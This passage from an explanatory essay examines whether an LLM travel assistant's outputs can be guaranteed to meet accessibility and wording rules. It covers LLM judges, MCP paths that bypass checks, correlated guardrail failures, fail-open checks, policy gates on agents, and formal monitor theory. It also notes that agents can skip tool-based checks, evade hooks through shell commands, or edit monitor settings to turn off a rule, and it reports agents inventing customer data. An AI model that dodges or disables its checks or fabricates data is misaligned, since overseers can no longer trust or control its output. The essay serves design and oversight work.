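Developers increasingly ask a model to judge what fixed code can't, such as whether a text alternative is useful. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* (Bled eConference, 2026), van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues tested whether a model could do the manual part of an accessibility audit. They built a browser extension that asked a locally hosted version of Microsoft's Copilot about one criterion at a time, and compared the model's findings with expert audits of two university web pages.

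The model located 58% and 60% of the faulty code on the two pages but named the right criterion for only 20% and 18% of the faults. Precision was 4.5% and 2.4%, so almost none of its findings appeared in the experts' audit. On each page, only one of its suggested improvements was fully correct. Van de Hoef and colleagues conclude that the results lack the accuracy and stability an audit needs. Their numbers support the conclusion about accuracy, but they report no repeated runs, so they haven't measured stability. The pages may also have changed between the experts' audit and the model's.

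Results from other tests look far better. Van de Hoef and colleagues cite Hinderks and colleagues, whose GPT-4o judge found 88% of the violations they had planted, while Google's Lighthouse found 24%. They also cite López-Gil and Pereira, whose model checked three criteria, including text alternatives and the purpose of links, and detected 87.2% of the problems in their test cases, some of which conventional tools had missed. In the AccessGuru study, a GPT-4o judge reported 104 useless labels and similar faults on 16 pages where a fixed-code checker had listed none, because such a checker doesn't test for them. The judge sometimes invented faults, and Fathallah and colleagues caught some of these with fixed code that discarded any finding that quoted an element not on the page.

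The successful tests used narrower tasks. Planted faults are often obvious, as in the study by Calò and colleagues, and a judge that checks three criteria has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that audits a real page against many.

Results from other fields also suggest that judges do well when they have something definite to compare with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge that decided whether a reported security flaw matched a known one agreed with two experts on 48 of 50 reports. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested ratings of answer accuracy, the best judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8.

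The direction of the errors varies, though. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on legal answers with those of people who had the official answer. By its figures, the judge was too strict, accepting 3% of the wrong answers and rejecting 15% of the right ones. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, found its judge too lenient. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave the answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave them 1.24. Kappa between the two was only 0.14, although the judge had the relevant policy text.

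A developer therefore can't rely on a judge's error rates from another task, and hardly any of these tests concern inclusive wording. People also disagree about the right words, as the experts did about interface labels, so high agreement with one person doesn't make a judge reliable.

The travel company can avoid some of this by asking the judge a more specific question than "Is this text alternative useful?", which invites disagreement. If the seat data show exits at rows 12 and 13, the company can ask whether the text tells the reader that, so the judge can compare the text with the data. Fixed code could do part of this check by searching for the two numbers, but it would also accept "There are no exits at rows 12 and 13."

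## Layered guardrails and the paths between tools

A check can only stop the outputs that reach it. Even with a reliable validator, the travel company may show travelers gray text on gray if the program displays some tool's results without validating them. A check has complete mediation, a term from computer security, if every path from a generative component to the user passes through it. The system then delivers only outputs that the check has accepted, which means that G lies inside A in the notation of the first section.

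Proofs about agents depend on this condition. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that an agent cannot act outside its policy, assuming that every change to the outside world goes through a single checked step. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) places a check between a model and its tools, and proves that the agent can't make a call the policy forbids, provided that every consequential call passes through the check and the check works from accurate data. Neither proof can establish that a particular application meets the condition, so somebody has to trace the application's paths to find out.

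### Paths around the page check

The travel company runs its check when the application assembles a results page, but MCP lets text and pictures reach the traveler in several other ways.

| What the traveler sees | Who produces it | Does the page check cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight description on the results page | The assistant | Yes |
| Chat reply that appears while the model writes | The assistant | No |
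| Request to approve a tool call | The assistant | No |
| Question and form that a server sends during a call | The server | No |
| Picture that the page loads from a link | The server | Only the address |
| Seat picker in its own frame | The server | No |

Approval requests can show users text that the assistant wrote, which is easy to overlook. Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending them to the server. Here those inputs include the assistant's image prompt, so a traveler could read "two stewardesses serving drinks" in an approval box before the picture exists.

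A server can also respond to a call by requesting more information. It sends a message and a description of a form, which the client presents to the user. In the documentation's example, the server requests a GitHub username. An airline's server could send a form with unclear labels this way, and the travel company's page check would never run on it.

When a picture comes as a link, the traveler may see a different picture from the one the program checked. The program downloads the picture and accepts it, but the browser downloads it again when it draws the page, and the server may return something else the second time. The company can avoid this by saving the picture it checked and displaying that copy.

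The client handles most of this traffic, so the company could allow only one function in the application to put anything on the screen, and run the checks inside that function. The checks would also have to cover tools that don't exist yet, because a server may change its list of tools at any time. LEANGUARD covers new tools by denying any call that no rule expressly permits, but this also blocks harmless actions that nobody has assessed. In one set of attack tests, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects its policy couldn't describe, such as general shell commands.

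### What MCP requires of tool results

The protocol lets a server publish an output schema for a tool but doesn't require one. If there is a schema, the server must return structured data that conforms to it, and the client should validate the data. In technical standards, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, so a client that skips validation can still comply. The travel company doesn't control the server, but it can make validation compulsory in its own client.

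Even then, the schema covers only the structured part of a result. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, a guide to the official Python software, distinguishes structured data meant for the application from content meant for the model. The software validates structured data before it leaves the server and returns an error if something is missing. But it creates no schema for pictures and audio by default, so an operator who uses it correctly may never validate a picture. A tool can also lose its schema by accident, because the software drops the schema without warning if a programmer returns an object without declaring the types of its fields.

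The picture has no dedicated field for a text alternative, but GenMCP, a software library whose types come from the official schema, lists an open field for additional information, `_meta`. The travel company and the operator of its image server could agree to put the text alternative there, but their agreement would not bind any other server. If the tool instead returned structured data with a required description, validation would catch a missing description.

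In the documentation's image example, the optional notes name the user as the intended audience, so a client may display the picture without passing it to the model. A developer's instruction to the model to inspect every picture would then have no effect, but a check in the client would still work.

Some companies route all their tool traffic through a gateway, which could also run checks. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), one advantage of the July version is that gateways can route traffic by a header that names the method and no longer have to inspect the messages. A gateway that reads only the header can detect a tool call but can't check the picture the tool returns.

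### Checks that the model can skip

MCP describes its tools as "model-controlled", so the model decides whether to call them, and offering an accessibility checker as a tool, as Deque does, does not enforce the check. Salesforce's *LWC MCP Tools Usage Considerations*, a page for web component developers, warns that some of its tools can call others but that these "aren't guaranteed to run". It suggests naming the desired tool in the prompt, which makes running the check a prompt-only rule.

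The checker's own error rate is then a poor guide to how many violations get through. With the general accessibility Skill that Huq and colleagues tested, the agents ran an accessibility check in only 11 of 24 runs, or about 46%. If a checker misses 10% of violations when it runs, it misses

1 − 0.46 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

of them overall. This assumes that agents are as likely to check a bad page as a good one.

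Many coding agents support hooks to prevent this. A hook is a command that the program around the model runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call or after a file edit, so the model can't skip it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested checks of this kind, which they call gates, on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. Before the agent changes a booking, fixed code compares the proposed change with the current database and the airline's policy, then either allows it or returns a reason for rejecting it. For example, one gate blocks cancellations that the fare or insurance rules don't allow. It takes the time of purchase from the booking record, so a customer can't change the result by lying about it.

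An automatic hook runs only on the events that trigger it. A hook that runs after the agent's usual editing tool may miss a change the agent makes to the same file with a shell command.

### How much three checks are worth

No single check catches everything, so developers often combine several, an approach known as defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as standard in safety-critical technology such as nuclear power, and argues that extreme safety usually requires it because no single technique is reliable enough.

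*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind the claim. If the first check misses a violation with probability m₁, the second with m₂ and so on, and their failures are independent, all n checks miss it with probability

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Three checks that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 0.1%.

The result is very different if the checks share half of their misses. Let 5% of all violations defeat all three checks, perhaps because every check reads the page's code and the fault appears only on the screen. Each check also misses another 5% of all violations independently of the others, which is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of those that remain. Together they miss

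0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%.

Out of 1,000 bad pages, the independent checks would let one through and the overlapping checks about 50. Adding more checks with the same blind spot can't bring the share that gets through below 5%.

Layered checks miss fewer violations when their errors are independent, but they also raise more false alarms, because a single false alarm is enough to reject an output. Three checks that each reject 5% of good pages would together reject about 14% of them if their errors were independent, but only 5% if they always rejected the same pages.

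Layers can also disable one another. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), researchers wrapped four defenses around an agent's memory, and one of the defenses lost access to the stored data and failed on every question until the researchers fixed it. They found the fault because the program crashed, and they note that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

### Different checks, different blind spots

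Safety engineers have long known that several safeguards can fail for the same reason. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, warns that redundancy doesn't imply independence. It describes safeguards, such as pressure relief, oxygen monitoring and ventilation, that work on different physical quantities. Using different kinds of safeguards helps but doesn't guarantee independence either.

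Even separate software teams tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were statistically independent. It also cites a study of code from twelve language models, in which a majority vote among five models gave less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

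Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between checks on agents' actions. The test included 560 actions that a check should block, such as dangerous commands. One check consisted of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. These are the results for two of the pairs:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Equivalent number of independent checks |
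|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Fixed patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The last column comes from the formula

n = ln(share missed by both) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the two individual miss rates. For the judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of what an independent check would have added. Yang found no clear advantage in using judges from different companies. The judges may partly fail together because some actions are hard to assess for any model, but Yang's estimates of how much this explains range from 32% to 62%.

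The fixed patterns probably overlapped less because they match characters in the proposed command without using a model. Yang doesn't conclude that the patterns are independent of the judges, because the pair in the table missed only seven actions together and the formal tests could not establish independence. Also, no attacker was trying to get past the checks.

A check can be independent and still perform poorly. The patterns missed 53% of 87 actions from areas they weren't written for, such as cloud security. Improving one check also doesn't always improve the combination. When Yang added more patterns, the share that the patterns missed on their own fell by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

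The study's conclusions also depended on how uncertain verdicts were counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person instead of blocking or allowing them. Counting these actions as caught reversed five conclusions, but there may be no person to review them.

The actions in this test had little to do with accessible pages, so the travel company can't adopt Yang's numbers. But it can easily repeat the test by running all its checks on the same faulty pages and counting the pages that every check accepts. For the cabin plan, it would make sense to pair a model judge with the fixed code described earlier, which searches the text alternative for the right row numbers. A second model judge reading the same text may well make the same mistake as the first.

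### What 40 agent programs actually check

Estimates of how well layered guardrails work together assume that each check tests what it should. Weng and colleagues examined this assumption at 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. The agents include coding assistants, research tools and programs that operate a web browser.

It is hard to find a missing check by reading code, because nothing in the code marks its absence. Weng and colleagues therefore worked out what each call needed separately from what it had, using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol:

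1. An agent described the task of each call without referring to the existing checks.
2. A second agent, which never had access to the code, used this description to derive the constraints that the call needed. For each one, it had to give an example of a failure that would occur without it.
3. A third agent listed the constraints in the actual code.
4. A fourth compared the two lists and classified each needed constraint as satisfied, partial, missing, in the wrong place or in conflict with the code.

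Three of the researchers reviewed the results, in full or in samples, and made 17,428 judgments. The final lists contained 2,699 needed constraints and 5,017 existing ones. Weng and colleagues sorted both by when they apply:

| When the constraint applies | Existing constraints that the program enforces | Needed constraints not fully met |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call, such as whether the input is complete | 99% | 62% |
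| In the request, such as the format of the answer | 33% | 47% |
| After the call, such as whether the chosen tool exists | At least 97% | 72% |

The programs stated the remaining 67% of constraints only in the request to the model and never verified them. Code cannot check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but 268 concerned form, which code can always check. For example, TradingAgents, a financial analysis program, tells its model to choose at most eight indicators from a list, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

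The programs enforced nearly all existing constraints on the model's replies, but their checks on replies were also the ones that most often fell short of what was needed. They mostly checked a reply's form, such as its structure, and not whether its content was acceptable. The most common problem overall was a check that covered only some values or situations. In 28 of the 40 systems, Weng and colleagues found checks that applied on one path through the program but not on another. These are failures of complete mediation inside a single program.

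Code checks ran before and after 82% of the calls, but only 5.3% of calls met every constraint they needed. The 5.3% figure is strict, because a call that meets nine of ten constraints counts as a failure. Each task typically needed four constraints. If each were met 37% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met only about 2% of the time. Protection was still poor, though, since the median call met only a third of its constraints.

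Members of the research team judged which constraints each call needed, so the figures also depend on their views, and the developers might disagree with some of them. The reviewers made these judgments without seeing the code, which reduces the risk that they simply approved what the programs already did.

When a call needed a capability-bound constraint, the program provided one only 25% of the time. It used a code check in another 40% of cases and only an instruction to the model in 8%. In 18 of the 23 systems that allowed the comparison, calls that determined what the program did next were no better protected than other calls.

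A final check on the page would miss many of these problems, because 71% of the model outputs went only to the program or to other models. The travel assistant's image prompt, for example, determines what the picture shows, but the traveler may never see it.

### When a failed check counts as approval

Weng and colleagues found that 30 of the 40 systems fail open in places, treating an invalid or missing reply as acceptable. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval.

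Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional safety check in which a model judges whether a tool call complies with a policy. The model can allow the call, deny it or refer it to the user. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails, the code returns "allow". Five of the six routes through this code allow the call. Two later safeguards would block the call if they received an error, but they receive an ordinary approval because the first check has already converted the error.

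Failing open can undo most of the benefit of layers. Take the three independent checks that together miss 0.1% of violations, and let all of them depend on a service that is unavailable 1% of the time. If they fail open, the share of violations that get through is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%,

eleven times as high as before. If they fail closed, no violations get through during an outage, but the company can't deliver any new pages either.

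Developers sometimes choose to fail open for this reason. If one of the airline gates crashes, the program allows the change, because Reddy, Challaram and Basu didn't want faulty gates to block legitimate requests. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose actions a model had to approve. After three rejections in a row, their program executed the agent's last proposal anyway so that the conversation could continue. This happened in 28 conversations, and the agent completed the task in only one of them.

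LEANGUARD fails closed, treating missing information as an error and blocking the call. This matters for rules with a negative condition, such as "allow a refund unless the ticket is non-refundable". If the fare record is missing, a simple program finds no evidence that the ticket is non-refundable and grants the refund.

When a check is unavailable, the company can fail closed and still show the traveler a plain list of flights. Its own code fills the list from the fare data, without using a model.

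### Does enforcement help agents finish their tasks?

An agent might complete fewer tasks if a program blocks some of its actions. Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company under a written policy. An automatic test then compares the final database with the correct one. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in several studies.

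| Study and setting | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy, Challaram and Basu, airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy, Challaram and Basu, airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Reddy, Challaram and Basu, eight shop tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Sankar and colleagues, three domains, denial without a reason | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, three domains, denial with a reason and a hint | 72.7% | 70.9% |
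| Sah and colleagues, airline, GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Sah and colleagues, airline, GLM-4-9B | 28.7% | 25.3% |

Enforcement helped most where the tools themselves allowed forbidden actions. The simulated airline's software carries out any correctly written cancellation, even if the policy forbids it. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the agent fails the task without receiving an error. Such silent failures made up 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures. A gate that blocks the cancellation gives the agent another chance. On tasks where a gate rejected something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, and a second round of tests reproduced the overall gain. The shop's software already rejects many forbidden changes, which left little for the gates to block. Success there fell slightly, but the drop is within the range of chance, and Reddy, Challaram and Basu attribute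 most of it to a bug in a gate.

The airline gates varied widely in quality. The cancellation gate rejected 161 changes, all correctly, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections were wrong. In a version with five gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 percentage points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6, even though one of them had made no wrong rejections. A correct rejection may still leave an agent unable to finish its task, although some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the gates for the same policy and tasks they tested them on, and they didn't repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment.

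In tests by Sankar and colleagues, five Qwen models made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade when run without enforcement, and none with LEANGUARD. Task success fell slightly with LEANGUARD, but the drop was not statistically significant when the agent received a reason and a hint. A model judge still found that agents broke the written policy in 6.5% of conversations with LEANGUARD, compared with 9.7% without it. The judge makes mistakes, but the formal policy also covers only the rules that a program can enforce on tool calls, so LEANGUARD guarantees less than the written policy is meant to require.

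Stricter permissions prevented much more legitimate work in another of their tests, which included attempts to trick the agent. When agents could read data but not change anything, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changes.

Sah and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of tasks ended both successfully and without a violation in most settings, even though their verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. This rate was already low without the verifier, between 0% and 2.6%. The verifier at least doubled the number of tokens the agents used. The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B's shop tasks, where 93.7% of conversations contained invented data, such as a made-up customer number, and nearly every completed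 task involved a violation. The same model acted as both agent and verifier, so both may have missed the same violations.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and rated the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has replicated it. They also note that runtime checks give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences, so an agent can take a series of permitted steps and still reach the wrong result.

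How well a policy fits the task also matters. In *Sapien* (2026), a program writes a policy for each task before the agent starts. These policies often prevented the agent from finishing because they rested on wrong assumptions about the data or the necessary steps. On one task, however, the policy kept the agent from straying and running out of turns. The effect can also depend on the model. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), blocking forbidden actions improved task success with a Claude Sonnet model but lowered it with a Qwen model.

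These experiments concern actions such as cancellations, which may be impossible to undo. For the travel company's three rules, the program can usually reject a page and request another before the traveler sees anything. If the company defines success only as the traveler receiving a list of flights, rejecting pages can only lower the success rate. But if a blind traveler must also be able to find the exit row, a page with a useless text alternative has already failed, and rejecting it gives the assistant another chance to succeed.

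## What a guarantee would require

Rejecting a bad page gives the assistant another chance, but it doesn't guarantee that every page a traveler receives is good. For that, everything the system can deliver (G) would have to lie inside the set of outputs that meet the rule as the developer means it (R). The argument that no company can promise this for an open-ended assistant has four premises:

1. Asking or training a model to follow a rule makes compliance likely, not certain.
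2. For some rules, no available check accepts only outputs that meet the rule as meant.
3. Some outputs may reach users without passing through a check.
4. The system must still give useful answers to open-ended requests.

If all four hold, the company can't guarantee that every output will meet every rule. Nothing rules out a violation, though one may never happen.

How much each premise matters depends on the rule. If no check captures a rule, it matters little whether some outputs bypass the check. Unchecked outputs matter most for rules such as contrast, which code can test well. The premise about usefulness matters for every rule, because a system can easily comply by only ever showing one approved page. Developers can challenge each premise, and each challenge yields a real guarantee but involves a tradeoff.

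### Removing the randomness

If a developer sets the temperature to zero and nothing else varies, the same input always produces the same output, so each request either always leads to a violation or never does.

This is enough for a guarantee if the company knows every possible input. Suppose the assistant writes an introduction to each of 200 destinations in three languages. Editors can read all 600 texts and correct the bad ones. But the company might as well store the approved texts instead of regenerating them, because a commercial service may return different text for the same input even at zero temperature. Small rounding differences between servers can change which token scores highest.

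Travelers, however, can type anything. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, they could write 10^30 different ten-word messages, which is too many to test, and changing one word may change the answer. A zero temperature therefore makes the program's choice of token predictable, but nobody can predict everything travelers will ask. A zero temperature also makes simple retries useless, since a request that once produced "stewardess" will produce it every time.

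### Narrowing the rule to what code can decide

If no program can check a rule, the company can also replace it with one that a program can check. The guarantee then covers the new rule, and it covers the original only if the new rule is stricter.

For example, the company could require every sentence about cabin crew to come from a set of 50 that editors have approved for any context. A program can enforce this perfectly. If the editors judged correctly, every such sentence also follows the rule on job titles. However, the assistant can no longer write thousands of other acceptable sentences. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one but may forbid harmless behavior.

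Most practical checks can pass an output that breaks the rule. The list of banned job titles, for example, misses violations that use none of the listed words, so guaranteeing that every output passes this check doesn't guarantee inclusive wording.

Somebody also has to write the narrower rule correctly, because a program would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Models have been unreliable at this. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

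### Sending everything through one checked exit

Complete mediation guarantees that every page shown has passed every check. One way to achieve it is to have a single function control the screen and run the checks. For ordinary text on a plain background, the contrast check nearly matches the rule, so complete mediation also comes close to guaranteeing that the text follows the rule.

The company has to establish complete mediation by examining its program, which can be difficult. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. A monitor enforces this rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The travel company's definition of "display" would have to include chat replies, approval boxes and error messages.

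The monitored program also mustn't be able to change the monitor. A coding agent with permission to edit the monitor's settings could turn off a rule it keeps breaking.

With a single exit, the company has to give up some features. It can't show text before checking it or load pictures from links whose contents may change. It also can't use the airline's seat picker unless it can inspect everything the picker displays.

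### Refusing, or falling back on a template

The remaining objection is that the system doesn't always have to give a useful, open-ended answer. The company could show a generated page only if a program has verified it, and otherwise refuse to answer or show a fixed template. If experts have thoroughly reviewed the template, every page the traveler sees complies with the rules.

If the program can verify 70% of pages, travelers get a plain list of flights from a template in place of the other 30%, although many of those pages may have been fine. The program also needs a reliable way to decide when to use the template. It can't rely on the model's stated confidence, which is another model output and may be wrong.

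Refusing also satisfies only rules that forbid something. For example, a blank page meets a rule against useless text alternatives, but not a rule that a blind traveler who asks for the exit row must learn where it is.

Some travelers may also be affected more than others. If cabin plans are the hardest pages to verify, travelers who need a description of one will get the template most often. The system would then follow its rules on every page while giving some disabled people worse service.

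### What Rice's theorem rules out

Mathematical limits on what programs can decide may seem to make any guarantee impossible. The best known is Rice's theorem, from *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), which concerns programs that list whole numbers. If some of the sets these programs list have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide from a program whether its set has that property. In its modern form, the theorem covers every such property of what programs compute, but not properties of how their code is written.

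No checker can decide, for every script, whether it ever turns the page's text gray on gray. Suppose one could. Take any program Q and write a script that first runs Q out of sight and then turns the text gray on gray. The text changes only if Q finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

The theorem matters if the travel assistant may write any kind of script. It doesn't apply to a finished sentence or a pair of colors, because these don't run. Code can't decide whether a text alternative is useful, but that is because nobody has defined usefulness in a way that a program can apply, not because of the theorem.

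Even for scripts, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all of them. Rice notes that "special methods for particular functions" will exist. The company could accept only scripts written in a small language with no command for changing colors. This would reject many harmless scripts, but no accepted script could turn the text gray. Schneider describes another method, proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys the rule. A computer can check the proof before running the program, even if finding the proof was hard.

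### Monitors that stop a run

Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far, but not what will happen next or what would have happened with other inputs. It can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if three conditions hold:

- Each run determines by itself whether it obeys the rule.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
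- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that something bad never happens. Here is how some possible rules for the travel assistant compare:

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it exactly by stopping the run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stewardess" never appears in a chat reply | Yes | The monitor can stop the reply before the word appears |
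| A description follows every image | No | An image without a description may get one in the next step |
| Hotel recommendations don't depend on the traveler's gender | No | One conversation doesn't show what another traveler would have been offered |
| Every traveler eventually gets an answer | No | However long the traveler has waited, the answer may still come |

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. A rule that no traveler may wait longer than ten seconds is a safety property, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Schneider uses a similar rule about access to a shared resource to show that a monitor must also be able to prevent the forbidden step.

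If each rule has a monitor that is guaranteed to enforce it, running the monitors together enforces all the rules. Without that guarantee, even a small failure rate for each monitor means that the chance of breaking at least one rule rises as rules are added.

### Monitors that hold back and edit output

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analyzed monitors that can not only stop a program but also suppress its steps or insert new ones. An edit automaton can both suppress and insert steps. The paper sets two requirements for good enforcement. Soundness means that everything the outside world observes obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule.

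An edit automaton can enforce the rule that a description must follow every image:

1. The assistant produces an image, and the monitor holds it back.
2. If a description comes next, the monitor releases both together.
3. If anything else comes next, or the output ends, the traveler never sees the image.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that for any rule a program can decide for each finite run, some edit automaton is both sound and transparent. The automaton holds back output until all the output so far obeys the rule, then releases it. If the complete run breaks the rule, the traveler gets only the longest beginning that obeys it.

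Enforcing more than safety properties can require delaying output. If each acceptable step must be released before the next one begins, and the program can take any steps in any order, even edit automata can enforce only safety properties. The travel company faces the same choice when it decides whether to stream a page or hold it until it is complete.

The proof also assumes that a program can already decide whether an output obeys the rule. Given a perfect check, an edit automaton can enforce the rule perfectly, but it doesn't provide the check. Ligatti and colleagues add that a monitor may be unable to produce the data it needs to insert, such as a secret key. Similarly, a monitor could add a missing description field to a hotel photo, but it couldn't fill in whether the entrance has a step if nobody had recorded this.

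### Why a cautious checker is still possible

Despite these results, a checker can still be right every time it accepts something. Rice's theorem means that no checker can correctly answer yes or no for every program, but a checker can reject any program it can't verify. Where a monitor can't enforce a rule exactly, it may be able to enforce a stricter one. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor that always produces the same output, whatever the program does, can enforce any property, "but often not in a useful manner".

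A developer can keep A, the set of accepted outputs, inside R by making A small enough, but it is hard to make A large enough to be useful. For text alternatives, people have to approve some templates in advance, such as "Exit rows: 12 and 13" with the row numbers filled in from the seat data. Each new template lets the assistant answer more requests but requires another human judgment. The guarantee then depends on those judgments and on the data.

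Dantas and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in their review. No approach was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirements and useful all at once. A cautious checker, for example, is sound but incomplete and somewhat less useful.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

If the company can't prove that violations are impossible, it can estimate how common they are by having people judge a sample of pages. People can judge whether a page follows the rule as intended, so the estimate need not rely on a substitute rule that code can check.

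Suppose each output breaks the rule with probability p. The chance that n independent tests find no violation is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a test of that size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The table shows what clean tests imply for a service with a million outputs a day.

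| Tests without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but no finite number of tests can bring the bound to zero. A single violation among the 3,000 outputs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

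The tests also have to be independent. If the company runs 300 requests ten times each, the ten answers to a request may all fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1%.

Inspectors also miss violations. If they overlook one in five at random, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. But if they always miss a certain kind, the test can't measure how common that kind is. Sighted inspectors who never use a screen reader could easily miss some faults this way.

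A low overall violation rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose 1% of travelers ask for a cabin plan, so a representative sample of 3,000 contains about 30 such requests. Even with no violations among those 30, the upper bound for cabin plans is 9.5%. The company would have to test cabin-plan requests separately to get a tighter bound.

### When the estimate stops being valid

The overall violation rate depends on how often each kind of request occurs and how often the system fails on it. In another made-up example, the assistant breaks the rule in 5% of its answers about cabin plans and in 0.01% of all others. If cabin plans make up 1% of requests, the overall rate is

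0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%.

If an advertising campaign raises their share to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 1%, even though nobody has changed the software. People who deliberately look for ways to break the rule can also raise the rate.

A new model or image tool changes the failure rates, so the 95% bound no longer applies. The new version may be better, but tests of the old one can't show that. The same is true if the image server's operator replaces its model without telling the travel company. The old results may still help the company decide what to test.

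The company can limit the problem by using a fixed model version where the provider allows it and repeating the tests after every change. It should also keep inspecting random samples of live pages, since it may not notice every change.

### The accessiBe case

Promising more than the evidence supports can have legal consequences. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against the company accessiBe. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe had since 2019 sold a website add-on called accessWidget, which customers installed with one line of code. The company claimed that installing it immediately met 30% of WCAG's requirements, that its AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours, and that new scans every 24 hours would keep the site compliant as its content changed.

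The FTC alleged that websites using accessWidget still broke WCAG criteria at levels A and AA. Photographs of filet mignon and bison had text alternatives such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and "gluten-free item". Keyboard users could get stuck in a reservation form, unable to move to another month. Some sites sent customers to finish a reservation on another company's website, which didn't have accessWidget installed and wasn't accessible. AccessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand.

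Two of the argument's premises apply here. A check that only tests whether a text alternative exists would accept the one about brown bread. A tool that covers only one website can miss part of a service, such as the outside reservation pages. The FTC also cites accessibility experts, including W3C, who say that no automated tool alone can determine whether a site meets accessibility standards.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of April 21, 2025 required accessiBe to pay $1 million. The company may not claim that its automated products can make any website compliant with WCAG, or keep it compliant, without competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Before customers pay, accessiBe must also tell them that the product doesn't repair other companies' domains unless those companies use it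 too. The order runs for at least 20 years.

AccessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The complaint doesn't give a failure rate. The order restricts what accessiBe may claim, but it doesn't prohibit automated repair or find that any customer broke an accessibility law. By the same standard, the travel company could advertise that its interface uses only color pairs with a tested contrast ratio, if that is true. It would need far more evidence to claim that its AI makes every page accessible.

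### Conformance and legal compliance

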